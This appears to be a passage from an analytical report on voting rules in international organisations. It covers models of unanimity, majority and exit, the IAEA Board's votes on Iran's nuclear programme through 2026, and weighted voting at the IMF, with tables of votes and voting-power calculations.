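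*Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) models a body whose member states are unequal. Again nobody enforces decisions and every state must take part, but the states can agree on partial action as a compromise. The best lasting arrangement is equivalent to giving states different numbers of votes. When the paper applies the model to the United Nations, voting power goes to a limited council with some rotating seats, much like the Security Council.

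In that application, Caro-Burnett uses "best" to mean best for the five permanent members, though similar results hold if the other states' welfare counts a little. Those states receive some influence because the action needs their participation. The model therefore explains why a founding group might choose such a council, but it does not show that all members would be better off with one.

*A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions* (Macé and Treibich, 2023), another successor, lets a winning majority impose its decision, so compliance is not in doubt. The difficulty is getting members to vote for proposals that hurt them a little and help the group a lot, in the expectation that others will later do the same for them.

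Their example has three members and two types of proposal. Type A proposals give one member a payoff of 5, another 1, and the third −3. Type B proposals give one member 5 and the other two −1 each. Both types give an average payoff of 1 per member, so the group does best by accepting every proposal. In a single vote, a unanimity rule would reject both types, and a simple majority rule would accept only type A.

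When members vote repeatedly, they can agree to support every proposal and to go back to voting selfishly if anyone breaks the agreement. Under unanimity, a breakdown means that nothing passes again. The most tempted member will then give up 3 to protect a future worth 1 per meeting if d is at least 0.75. Under simple majority, a breakdown does less harm because A proposals still pass. If 90 percent of proposals are of type A, continued cooperation adds only 0.1 per meeting, so a member asked to give up 1 on a B proposal will agree only if d is at least 0.91. When d is at least 0.75 but below 0.91, only unanimity lets the group accept everything.

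In Maggi and Morelli's model, the best rule is either unanimity or the ideal majority. Macé and Treibich study a more general version and find that a supermajority can also be best. They also show that if members are patient enough, every proposal that passes can have unanimous support, even when the rule requires far less. This may be one reason why organisations with majority rules so often decide by consensus.

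This defence of unanimity has the same gap as Maggi and Morelli's when dangers move fast. It too assumes that rejecting a proposal leaves members no worse off, and that each proposal is unrelated to the last. Unanimity works well in the example because members fear the threat of permanent deadlock. In an epidemic, members who carried out that threat would harm themselves, and a government that expects them to relent has less reason to cooperate.

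### Majority rule with a veto

A body could also let every state keep its veto without counting every "no" vote as a veto. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose letting members vote yes, vote no or veto. A proposal passes if it has a majority and nobody vetoes it.

The working-paper version, *Get Rid of Unanimity*, describes the problem as a tension between pooling information and protecting minorities. Under ordinary unanimity, a state with mildly reassuring evidence about an outbreak can report it only by blocking the response. With a separate veto, it can vote no and let the majority weigh its evidence against everyone else's. A state that the response would seriously harm can still veto it.

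The gain in accuracy can be large. If no member has a reason of its own to use the veto, the new rule works like a simple majority. In the earlier example of 35 members, a simple majority avoided nearly all the errors that strategic voting caused under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues prove that majority rules with a veto make some members better off than commonly used unanimity rules do, and none worse off.

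In an article for the World Economic Forum (2015), the same economists report laboratory experiments that strongly support a rule closely related to this one, unanimity with constructive abstention, which lets a member abstain without blocking the decision. A body that already decides by consensus could easily adopt it, since no government would have to give up its veto.

The proposal is weakest when a body must act against one of its members. The working paper assumes that the group wants to change the status quo only if nobody ends up worse off. By that standard, an inspection that exposes a secret weapons programme should not go ahead, because it harms the government hiding the programme. A veto suits cases where states have similar interests but are unsure about the danger. But if the suspected state is a voting member, it will veto the inspection.

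### The option of leaving

Maggi and Morelli model states that can disobey but have no option to leave. Daßler and colleagues include that option in their paper interpreting exit clauses as insurance. In their model, a core group of states can pass policies that benefit itself at the expense of a weaker group, which can accept them or leave.

Suppose membership is worth 4 to the weaker group, and leaving without a legal right would harm it by another 3 through disruption and lost reputation. The core can then impose policies that harm the group by up to 7 before it leaves. A free right of exit lowers that limit to 4, and a veto lowers it to zero. An exit clause therefore protects states less than a veto does, but it still lets the body act by majority.

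The limit is lower if a state gains by escaping the rules while the others keep following them. If that gain is worth 2, the core can take only 5 without an exit clause and 2 with one. Arms control and restrictions on dangerous research create this temptation, so a majority in those fields can demand less of a reluctant state before it leaves.

### What the record shows

The rules that founders choose fit parts of the theory. Founders strongly prefer unanimity in security bodies, and Blake and Payton found that economic organisations other than banks and commodity bodies are 36 percentage points more likely to have a unanimity rule. Both results are consistent with unanimity for sensitive matters, but they fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that governments want control over whatever matters most to them and give little thought to whether others will comply.

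States rarely withdraw from international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, across 198 countries and 534 organisations, an average of three or four a year and less than one per organisation over the whole period. About 90 percent of threats to withdraw are not carried out, and about half of the states that leave later rejoin.

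These figures understate the influence of exit, because states that get what they want by threatening to leave don't withdraw. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. It won lower costs and dropped the threat before the waiting period for leaving ended. Most organisations have such a period, usually six months to a year, which gives the remaining members time to bargain. In that time, a danger that doubles every 90 days would grow by a factor of between 4 and 17.

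Researchers disagree about whether majority rule drives states out. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawal. In their analysis, states are most likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from the other members' or their power is declining. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) does find a link, based on 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. It reports that states, and democracies in particular, are more likely to leave organisations in which members have given up their vetoes or delegated tasks to independent officials. One of its examples is Britain, which left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1985 after most members rejected British proposals for reform.

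The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Authority, broadly defined, includes strong enforcement and large secretariats as well as majority voting, so a null result for authority does not rule out an effect of voting. Selection may also hide such an effect, because states that expect to lose votes can stay out or insist on unanimity before they join, which leaves majority-rule organisations with members who mind losing less. States with unusual preferences are also the most likely to be outvoted, so divergent preferences and majority rule may together make exit more likely. Even if majority voting doubled the risk of exit, withdrawals would still be uncommon.

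A low average withdrawal rate is less reassuring when a body depends on one or two members, as the WHO found when the United States left. States that return can be away for years. The United States stayed out of UNESCO for about 20 years after its first withdrawal and five years after its second, and it is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

Withdrawal is also the easiest form of resistance to count. A state can remain a member and stop obeying, as Iran did when it suspended cooperation with the IAEA. None of these datasets records how often outvoted governments carry out the decisions they opposed. Maggi and Morelli's model centrally predicts that these governments comply when future cooperation is worth more to them than what they lose by complying. The rules founders choose support this prediction, but without compliance data there is no direct test of it.

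## Consensus with a majority vote in reserve: the IAEA Board

Many international bodies that can decide by majority seek consensus first and vote only if that fails. They hope that governments will carry out a decision they have accepted, or at least not opposed. The IAEA Board works this way. It has voted on Iran's nuclear programme four times since June 2025, and the majority won easily each time, but in November 2026 inspectors still could not enter the sites that worried them most.

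### How a body reaches consensus

Delegations in a consensus negotiation usually work from a text that the chair writes. The chair asks them privately what they could accept, circulates a draft, and revises it until nobody seems likely to object. At the meeting, the chair asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody speaks, declares the text adopted. At the Law of the Sea conference, the committee chairs issued a single negotiating text in 1975 to replace many competing proposals. From then on, a government that wanted something different had to ask for a change to a draft that everyone else was already discussing.

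A silence procedure lets a body adopt a text without meeting. The chair sends out the text, and it takes effect unless a member objects, or "breaks silence", before a deadline. When Covid-19 stopped the UN General Assembly from meeting in March 2020, the Assembly let its president put decisions through this way with at least 72 hours' notice. The procedure saves time when governments have no strong views, but it does not weaken the veto, because one objection still stops the text and sends the chair back to negotiate.

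International bodies differ over what counts as an objection. Payton distinguishes consensus as a way of negotiating, which aims at a text everybody can support, from consensus as an outcome, which requires only that nobody objects. The by-laws of the IMF and the World Bank don't use the word "consensus" but require the chairman to "ascertain a sense of the meeting", which leaves room to pass over mild dissent. Payton finds it puzzling that the WTO, with 153 members at the time, almost never voted, since so many governments could hardly have agreed so often. Some must have kept quiet about decisions they disliked, perhaps because standing alone is embarrassing or because they expected a favour in return.

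### How a possible vote changes the bargaining

Payton says that states bargain in "the shadow of the vote". If members can fall back on a majority vote, an objector can delay a proposal and win changes to it, but cannot block it.

Suppose the sponsors of a resolution value a strong text at 10 if it passes by consensus, 7 if it passes by a divided vote, and 0 if it fails. If the body can act only by consensus, an objector can weaken the text until it is worth barely more than 0 to the sponsors. If the sponsors can call a vote and are sure to win it, they will refuse any compromise worth less than 7. If they have only an even chance of winning, that threshold falls to 3.5, and the objector can extract more concessions. The objector's influence therefore depends on how the sponsors expect a vote to go, even if none takes place.

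On the same numbers, consensus is worth 3 more to the sponsors than a divided vote, which limits how long they should keep negotiating. If each month of delay loses them 1, they should call a vote once they expect agreement to take more than three months. If the danger is growing so fast that each month loses them 3, the limit is one month. Sponsors who keep seeking consensus well beyond that point either value unity very highly or doubt that they could win a vote.

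This also explains why Western powers pressed for consensus in bodies where they could be outvoted. Payton expects weaker states in the minority to do the same.

### Does consensus slow bodies down?

In the survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, delegates gave organisations with consensus rules lower ratings for problem-solving. Governments often insist on consensus for the subjects that divide them most, so the lower ratings may reflect the subjects rather than the rule. The data on European law-making have the same weakness.

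Heidi Hardt's *Time to React* (2014) compares how quickly four regional organisations responded to crises: the African Union, the European Union, the Organization of American States, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. All four normally decide by consensus, yet their response times differed. Hardt, who also interviewed their ambassadors, emphasises informal relations, since ambassadors who know and trust each other can deal with objections before the formal meeting. The consensus rule cannot explain the differences because all four organisations share it, and the comparison does not show how much time a majority vote would have saved. It does give a reason to prefer a standing body, whose members meet every week, over a conference that assembles after the danger has appeared.

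The WHO's talks on sharing pathogens, which run by consensus, have gone far past their deadlines. In December 2021 governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty by May 2024. They adopted it a year late, in May 2025, without its most disputed part. That part is an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would supply some of the resulting vaccines and medicines in return. The annex was due in May 2026, and the treaty cannot open for signature without it. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reported that governments had made progress but were still negotiating when their eighth meeting on the annex ended on 18 September 2026, nearly five years after the process began.

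The WHO's constitution lets its Assembly adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so the lack of a voting rule was not the problem. When Slovakia demanded a vote in committee in May 2025, the treaty passed by 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. A vote on the annex would be less useful, because the system needs samples from the countries where outbreaks start and products from the countries where the manufacturers are. A majority that outvoted either group could end up with a treaty that the group declined to join. The industrialised states had the same leverage at the Law of the Sea conference. In both cases the delay comes largely from the need to get particular states to join, and a lower voting threshold would not remove that need.

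### Who sits on the Board and what needs a vote

Each member of the IAEA Board has one vote, but the rules for filling seats favour states with advanced nuclear technology. Under the IAEA's Statute, each outgoing Board designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced state from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. In practice this fills 13 seats. The General Conference, in which all member states sit, elects the other 22 members for two years, with a fixed number from each region. Elected members must step down when their term ends, while the Board designates the leading nuclear states again every year.

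Governments have argued over this arrangement since before the agency existed. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew (2026) recounts that India's delegate to the 1956 drafting talks warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation" in the atomic age. Israel complained that no major organisation chose its governing body by such a tortuous method. A 1999 amendment on the distribution of seats had still not entered into force in 2026, because two thirds of all member states must accept a change to the Statute.

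Decisions about a suspected weapons programme are much easier to make. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require a two-thirds majority to set the budget, appoint the Director General, change or suspend the rules, or reopen within four months a proposal on which the Board has already decided. Nearly everything else takes a simple majority, including finding that a state has broken its obligations and reporting it to the Security Council.

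Abstentions do not count when the Board calculates a majority. The Board needs 24 governors present, but if 11 of them abstain, a vote of seven to six is enough. A government that wants neither to accuse Iran nor to defend it can therefore stay neutral without blocking the others. Under a rule that required a majority of all 35 members, an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against.

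The rules also allow the Board to act fast. Any Board member, the chairman or the Director General can call a meeting, normally with 72 hours' notice, which the chairman can waive in exceptional circumstances. Sponsors normally have to circulate a proposal the day before. Any governor can move to close the debate, and the Board votes on that motion after hearing at most two opponents. When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the Board met in emergency session on 16 June.

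The Board seldom uses these powers in ordinary business. Diplomats call the custom of adopting decisions without a vote the "spirit of Vienna", and states that lose a vote still invoke it.

### From the inspectors' report to the Security Council

The Statute sets out what happens when a state breaks its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check its nuclear material. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it at once. It also "shall report" the matter to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

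None of these steps has a deadline. The Board can investigate for as long as it likes before making a finding, and in practice it can also delay reporting the finding after making one. A single member also cannot force an unwilling state to open a site. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection that a member demands goes ahead unless other members vote to stop it.

The table gives the Board's main votes in four cases. The last column measures time from the first substantial evidence, and the starting point is partly a matter of judgement. For North Korea, the starting point is mid-1992, when the first inspections found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. For the first Iranian case, it is August 2002, when an exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. For Syria, it is April 2008, when the United States gave the agency intelligence about a suspected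 reactor that Israel had bombed the previous September. The second Iranian case concerns questions that had been open since 2019.

| Date | State | Decision | For–against–abstaining | Months since first evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1993 | North Korea | Finding and report to the Security Council | 28–2–4 | about 9 |
| 24 September 2005 | Iran | Finding | 22–1–12 | about 37 |
| 4 February 2006 | Iran | Report to the Security Council | 27–3–5 | about 42 |
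| 9 June 2011 | Syria | Finding and report to the Security Council | 17–6–11 | about 37 |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran | Finding | 19–3–11 | more than 72 |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran | Repeated demand for access, no report | 21–3–10 | more than 84 |
| 9 September 2026 | Iran | Report to the Security Council | 23–3–8 | more than 87 |

Each of these decisions had at least one opponent, so none would have passed in that form by consensus. All seven would have passed under the rule the Board uses for its budget, which requires two thirds of the votes cast. The results change more if abstentions count against a decision. If each had needed 24 votes, two thirds of the full Board, only the decisions on North Korea in 1993 and Iran in February 2006 would have passed, and the report of September 2026 would have failed by one vote. The finding against Syria fell short even of 18 votes, a majority of the full Board.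 Governments might have voted differently under another rule, since abstaining is politically easier when it does not block anything.

The voting threshold explains little of the delay. In 2025 the Director General issued his report on 31 May and the Board made its finding twelve days later. The agency and the Board had spent the preceding six years on inspections, requests for explanations, and five resolutions urging Iran to cooperate. The agency needed some of that time to work out where old traces of uranium came from, but some of the delay came from governments that preferred another warning to a formal accusation. The North Korean case shows that the Board could move much faster when the evidence was strong and the state was openly refusing an inspection.

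### When the Board found Iran in non-compliance

Accounts of the latest case give different dates for the finding. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) places it in June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. The agency's own documents date it a year earlier.

In the third paragraph of its resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA Board "finds" that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constitute non-compliance. A November 2025 resolution, in which the Board again called on Iran to cooperate, also refers to a finding made on 12 June. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board recalls the finding and regrets that Iran has not remedied its non-compliance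 "over the past 12 months", but makes no new finding.

The Board acted on an IAEA report of 31 May 2025, which concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency believed that these places belonged to a structured secret programme that had run until the early 2000s. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the vote, so the finding cannot rest on Iran's conduct after the strikes. The Board's later demands for access do rest on that conduct.

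Diplomats said 19 members voted for the June 2025 resolution, according to MyJoyOnline. Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed it, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, DW reported. In June 2026 one member lost its vote because it had not paid its contributions, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

### Fifteen months before the report

The Board made its finding in June 2025 but did not report it immediately. In its resolution, the Board promised only to "address the timing and content" of the report later. The report came 454 days after the finding, compared with 133 days in 2005 and 2006. For North Korea and Syria, the Board made its finding and reported it on the same day.

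The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) gives the sponsors' account of the delay, in a joint statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It lists five meetings from June 2025 to June 2026 at which the Board could have reported Iran but chose to give it more time. At the end of that period, Iran was allowing no inspections. The four governments concluded that more patience was unlikely to change Iran's course.

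The delay did win votes. According to Iran Daily's *Tehran decries IAEA's 'illegal' resolution, vows countermeasures*, the November 2025 resolution passed by 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions. Support rose to 21 by June 2026 and 23 by September, while abstentions fell to eight. The Board had the same 35 members throughout, because membership changes only when the annual General Conference ends in September. So at least four governments moved from abstaining to supporting the sponsors, perhaps because Iran's refusals had become harder to excuse. But the majority had already been large enough to act in November, and Russia and China, whose votes would have made the difference at the next stage, did not change their positions.

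At least some of the 454 days served a purpose, because the Board wanted to leave room for talks between Iran and the United States, and a deal would have been worth more than a report. But the agency knew less with every month that passed. Before the strikes, it had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade and enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* notes that nobody outside Iran knows how much survived, though the agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site.

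### A majority in Vienna and a veto in New York

The strongest step available to the Board is to report a state to the Security Council, which decides on sanctions and force. On its own authority, the Board can cut off the agency's technical assistance, ask for the return of materials, and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights. These measures would do little to a government that has its own enrichment technology.

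Eight days after the Board's report, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal in the Security Council to extend the work of an expert panel that monitors UN sanctions on Iran. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, reports 11 votes in favour, two more than the Council needs, with two against and two abstaining. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) quotes the Russian delegation's argument that the resolution behind the 2015 nuclear deal had expired in October 2025, so the Council no longer had any basis for discussing the matter.

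The General Assembly met on 1 October to examine the veto, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), but it cannot overturn one. The Security Council discussed the Board's report on 27 October, 48 days after the vote in Vienna. At that meeting Russia again disputed the legality of the proceedings and China criticised American policy, according to PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because of the vetoes.

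The referral told the Council little that it did not already know. The Director General can inform the Council without a vote, and a later IAEA report records that he did so on 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began. He was also already sending it his regular reports on Iran. UN sanctions had returned in September 2025, almost a year before the referral, through a separate procedure that Russia and China could not block. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records the failed vote to keep the sanctions suspended.

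The earlier cases suggest that the size of the Board's majority matters less than who is in it. In February 2006 Russia and China voted to report Iran, and the Security Council later ordered it to stop enriching uranium and then imposed sanctions. In 2011 both voted against reporting Syria, and the Council took no action. North Korea fits this pattern less well. China opposed the report in April 1993 but only abstained the next month, when the Council asked North Korea to reconsider its decision to leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. That resolution contained no sanctions, which probably made it easier for China to let it pass. Four cases cannot establish a rule, but a sponsor trying to predict the Council's response would learn more from how Russia and China vote than from the votes of the other 33 members.

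This weakens the case for majority voting at the Board but does not support consensus. Requiring agreement from Russia and China in Vienna would have meant facing their objections earlier, and the result might have been a weaker text or none. The simple majority at least produced an official judgement on the evidence, but it could not overcome a second decision rule that favours inaction.

### The argument over the referral

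Iran, Russia and China object to the referral on grounds of law, procedure and fairness. In a joint statement of 9 September 2026, which the Arms Control Association quotes, they said the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risks turning a technical matter into a political one. Iran's mission in Vienna complained that the Board had adopted the resolution "nonconsensually". Esmaeil Baghaei, an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman, said that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). His figure is right, since three of the 35 members voted against, eight abstained and one did not vote, as the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council* noted.

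The complaint about procedure has little legal force, because the rules require only a majority of those voting, but it is stronger as a political argument. If part of a decision's value lies in showing that the world agrees, a text adopted with 23 of 35 votes is worth less than one that nobody opposed. Iran can also point to two great powers on its side.

The Western governments have the stronger legal argument. They reply that the Statute obliges the Board to report any non-compliance it finds, and the words "shall report" support them. That reading is awkward for the sponsors too, because it implies that the Board neglected a duty for 15 months while they were members. The Western governments also deny that the report rules out diplomacy, and the resolution itself supports a negotiated settlement.

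Baghaei mainly argues that Iran was never in non-compliance, because the American and Israeli attacks caused the supposed violations. This cannot be true of the June 2025 finding, which came before the attacks and concerned much older activities. The argument is a more serious reply to the later complaints about access. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told the Board in September 2026 that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In November, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), he argued that holding Iran responsible for the interruption reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim.

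The Western governments respond by citing the Director General's assessment that no technical obstacle prevents access and that his inspectors are ready to return. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November. They also maintain that a state cannot unilaterally suspend its safeguards obligations, which the Board's resolution of June 2026 affirms.

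These replies address whether inspectors could work at the sites, but not what Iran might fear from the results. An accurate inventory would show where the surviving uranium is, and the United States, which is among the governments demanding it, has bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In the terms of Maggi and Morelli's model, the attacks gave Iran a much stronger incentive not to comply, whatever the legal position. The fear may also be a convenient excuse for hiding material that Iran would have hidden anyway, and without inspections outsiders have no good way to tell.

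### Whether the votes drove Iran away

The Board voted on 12 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and at the start of July Iran put into effect a law that suspended cooperation with the agency. The vote and the attack came so close together that we cannot tell from the timing how much each contributed to the loss of access. The one-day gap also does not show that the vote prompted the attack, because an operation on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare. Israel may, however, have considered the Board's timetable when it chose the date.

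What Iran did or announced before it was bombed is better evidence. DW reported that Iran responded to the finding by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant, and that its foreign ministry and atomic energy organisation said they had "no choice but to respond". These statements connect the vote to a threat of escalation, but not to the suspension of inspections, which Iran enacted only after the attacks. A government may also use an unwelcome vote as the occasion for something it already meant to do.

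The November 2025 vote more plausibly did damage. That September, Iran and the agency had agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Davenport (2025) writes in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the November resolution prompted Iran to formally cancel the agreement. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the United States and the three European sponsors had "killed" it. But he had already declared the agreement irrelevant in October, after UN sanctions returned. The resolution may have ended an agreement that could still have worked, or it may only have given Iran an occasion to cancel one that had already failed.

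Inspections have also resumed in part after a vote. In the months before the referral of September 2026, Iran admitted no inspectors anywhere. In the following quarter it let them into the undamaged Bushehr power plant, which Murphy reports was the only place they inspected. This does not show that the referral worked, just as the earlier sequence does not prove that the Board's finding backfired. Bushehr is of little use for hiding enriched uranium, and Iran had allowed visits there before.

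On 13 November 2026, Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran refused to discuss monitoring while it faced military threats. President Masoud Pezeshkian had said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. If those statements are sincere, Iran's condition for readmitting inspectors is an assurance against further attack, which the Board cannot give by any majority.

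## Weighted voting: the International Monetary Fund

On the IAEA Board, Burkina Faso's vote counts as much as China's, but the majority could do little once Russia and China refused to follow its decision. The founders of the IMF gave more votes to the states that supply most of the Fund's money than to the states that borrow it. The Fund can approve an emergency loan within two weeks, but one change to the distribution of votes took more than five years to come into force.

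### From quotas to votes

Each member has a quota, measured in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit whose value depends on a basket of five currencies. The quota sets the most a member must pay in, guides how much it can borrow, and determines most of its votes. A member receives one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member (Merling, 2023).

Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, according to Yaregal (2026), *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*. The quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, so the other 1,452 are basic votes. Across all 191 members, basic votes total about 277,000 of some 5.04 million votes, or 5.5 percent.

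They matter only to very small members. Most of the table's quota shares come from the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), and the voting shares follow from the formula above.

| Member | Share of quotas (%) | Share of votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.43 | 16.5 |
| Japan | 6.47 | 6.1 |
| China | 6.40 | 6.1 |
| Germany | 5.59 | 5.3 |
| France and the United Kingdom, each | 4.23 | 4.0 |
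| India | 2.75 | 2.6 |
| Brazil | 2.32 | 2.2 |
| Ethiopia | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Marshall Islands | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Basic votes give the Marshall Islands about thirty times the voting share that its quota alone would. Basic votes originally made up about 11 percent of all votes, but their share fell to about 2 percent as quotas grew. A reform agreed in 2008 tripled them and fixed their share of the total, so later quota increases cannot reduce it.

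Members negotiate the quotas, using a formula as a guide. The current formula, also from 2008, weights a country's GDP at 50 percent, its openness to trade and finance at 30 percent, the variability of its international receipts and capital flows at 15 percent, and its reserves at 5 percent. It then compresses the results slightly in favour of smaller economies.

### How directors cast votes for groups

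Each member appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or central bank head. The governors normally meet once a year and delegate most business to an Executive Board of 25 directors, which usually meets several times a week, according to the IMF.

Eight directors each represent a single country: the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The others represent groups of countries. In 2020, two directors represented 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2020), which monitors the Fund and the World Bank. The region gained a third director in November 2024, when the Board grew from 24 seats to 25.

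A director must cast all of a group's votes the same way. Suppose a group contains one country with 2 percent of the votes and nine with 0.1 percent each. If the large country supports a loan and the director follows it, all 2.9 percent count in favour, even if the other nine governments are opposed. Discussion is faster among 25 directors than it would be among 191 members, but many small members have no vote of their own on a loan.

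Directors seldom vote formally, but when the chair judges the sense of the meeting, everyone present knows how many votes each speaker can cast.

### Three majorities

Most decisions, including loans, need more than half the votes cast. The G7 countries together hold about 41 percent of the votes, so even they need support from other members. For other decisions, the Fund's Articles of Agreement require 70 or 85 percent of all votes, whether or not they are cast, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

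| Majority | Decisions that need it | Smallest share that can block |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of votes cast | Loans, lending policies, extensions of deadlines | Half of votes cast |
| 70 percent of all votes | The interest rate on SDRs; suspending a member's voting rights | Just over 30 percent, for example the United States, Japan, Germany and France |
| 85 percent of all votes | Changing quotas; creating new SDRs; expelling a member; amending the Articles | Just over 15 percent, for example the United States alone |

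The examples come mainly from a list by the IMF's legal department. Expelling a member also requires a majority of the governors, and an amendment also requires acceptance by three fifths of the members, so both decisions need a double majority.

If every other member agrees on something, they have 83.5 percent of the votes, which is 1.5 points too few. The American share of the votes was once much larger. As it fell, the members raised the threshold for amendments from 80 to 85 percent, which preserved the veto. (Intelsat's founders gave the United States a comparable blocking position.)

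Published accounts often describe these rules imprecisely. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* gives the United States 17.43 percent of the voting power, but that is its share of quotas. The Bretton Woods Project writes that substantive issues need 85 percent, although approving a loan does not require that majority.

Other members can also combine to block a decision that needs 85 percent of the vote. Japan, China and Germany together have 17.5 percent. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original BRICS group, have about 14.2 percent, just short of a veto. With Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which joined later, they have about 16.9 percent. The ten countries could use that share in a vote of the governors, but on the Executive Board several of them share a director with other countries.

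### A nine-member example

A small example shows how the threshold for passing a proposal changes the value of a large voting share. In a hypothetical body of nine members, one has 20 votes and the other eight have 10 each, for a total of 100. Each member either supports a proposal or does not, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible coalitions of supporters, including the empty one.

Under a simple majority, a coalition needs at least 60 votes, since votes come in tens and 50 is not enough. A coalition with the large member needs at least four small ones, which gives 70 + 56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 163 winning coalitions. A coalition without the large member needs at least six small ones, which gives another 28 + 8 + 1 = 37, for a total of 200. At 85 percent, the eight small members cannot pass a proposal by themselves because they have only 80 votes. The large member needs at least seven of them, which leaves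 8 + 1 = 9 winning coalitions.

The Banzhaf index measures a member's power by counting the winning coalitions in which it is critical, meaning that the coalition would lose if the member left. A member's index is its count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

| Votes needed | Winning coalitions | Large member critical in | Each small member critical in | Large member's index | Each small member's index |
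|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 200 (39%) | 126 | 56 | 22% | 9.8% |
| 70 | 102 (20%) | 84 | 42 | 20% | 10% |
| 85 | 9 (1.8%) | 9 | 7 | 14% | 10.8% |

In the last row, the large member has acquired a veto, yet its index has fallen from 22 to 14 percent because the small members have nearly acquired vetoes too. Each of them is critical in seven of the nine winning coalitions, and any two of them can block a proposal. The large member therefore has much more trouble getting anything passed. Under a simple majority, its support turns a losing proposal into a winning one in 126 of the 256 possible line-ups of the other eight members, compared with nine at 85 percent.

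A high threshold therefore suits a large member that mostly wants to block decisions. A large member that expects to need quick action, such as a rescue for a neighbour in crisis, would do better with a simple majority, even though it could then be outvoted.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but allies tend to vote together, so it describes the voting rule better than it predicts votes. It also misses the influence of a large member that others consult before making proposals.

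### The same votes at different speeds

The Fund made decisions under different voting thresholds during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the thresholds can be compared within one emergency. In the first three rows of the table, the period starts on 11 March 2020, when the WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic. In the other rows, it starts with a political agreement or a call for action.

| Decision | Threshold | Approved or in effect | Days |
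|---|---|---|---|
| First emergency loan, to the Kyrgyz Republic | Simple majority | 26 March 2020 | 15 |
| Doubling of the annual limit on emergency loans | Simple majority | 6 April 2020 | 26 |
| New SDRs worth $650 billion | 85 percent | 23 August 2021 | 530 |
| New SDRs worth $250 billion, after a G20 call on 2 April 2009 | 85 percent | 28 August 2009 | 148 |
| Quota reform that G20 ministers agreed on 23 October 2010 | 85 percent, then ratification | 26 January 2016 | 1,921 |

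The Board decided on the emergency loans by consensus, but could have used a simple majority vote if consensus had failed. It set the higher lending limit to expire after six months, which probably made the limit easier to accept, and later renewed it. By October 2020 the Fund had approved financing for about 80 countries.

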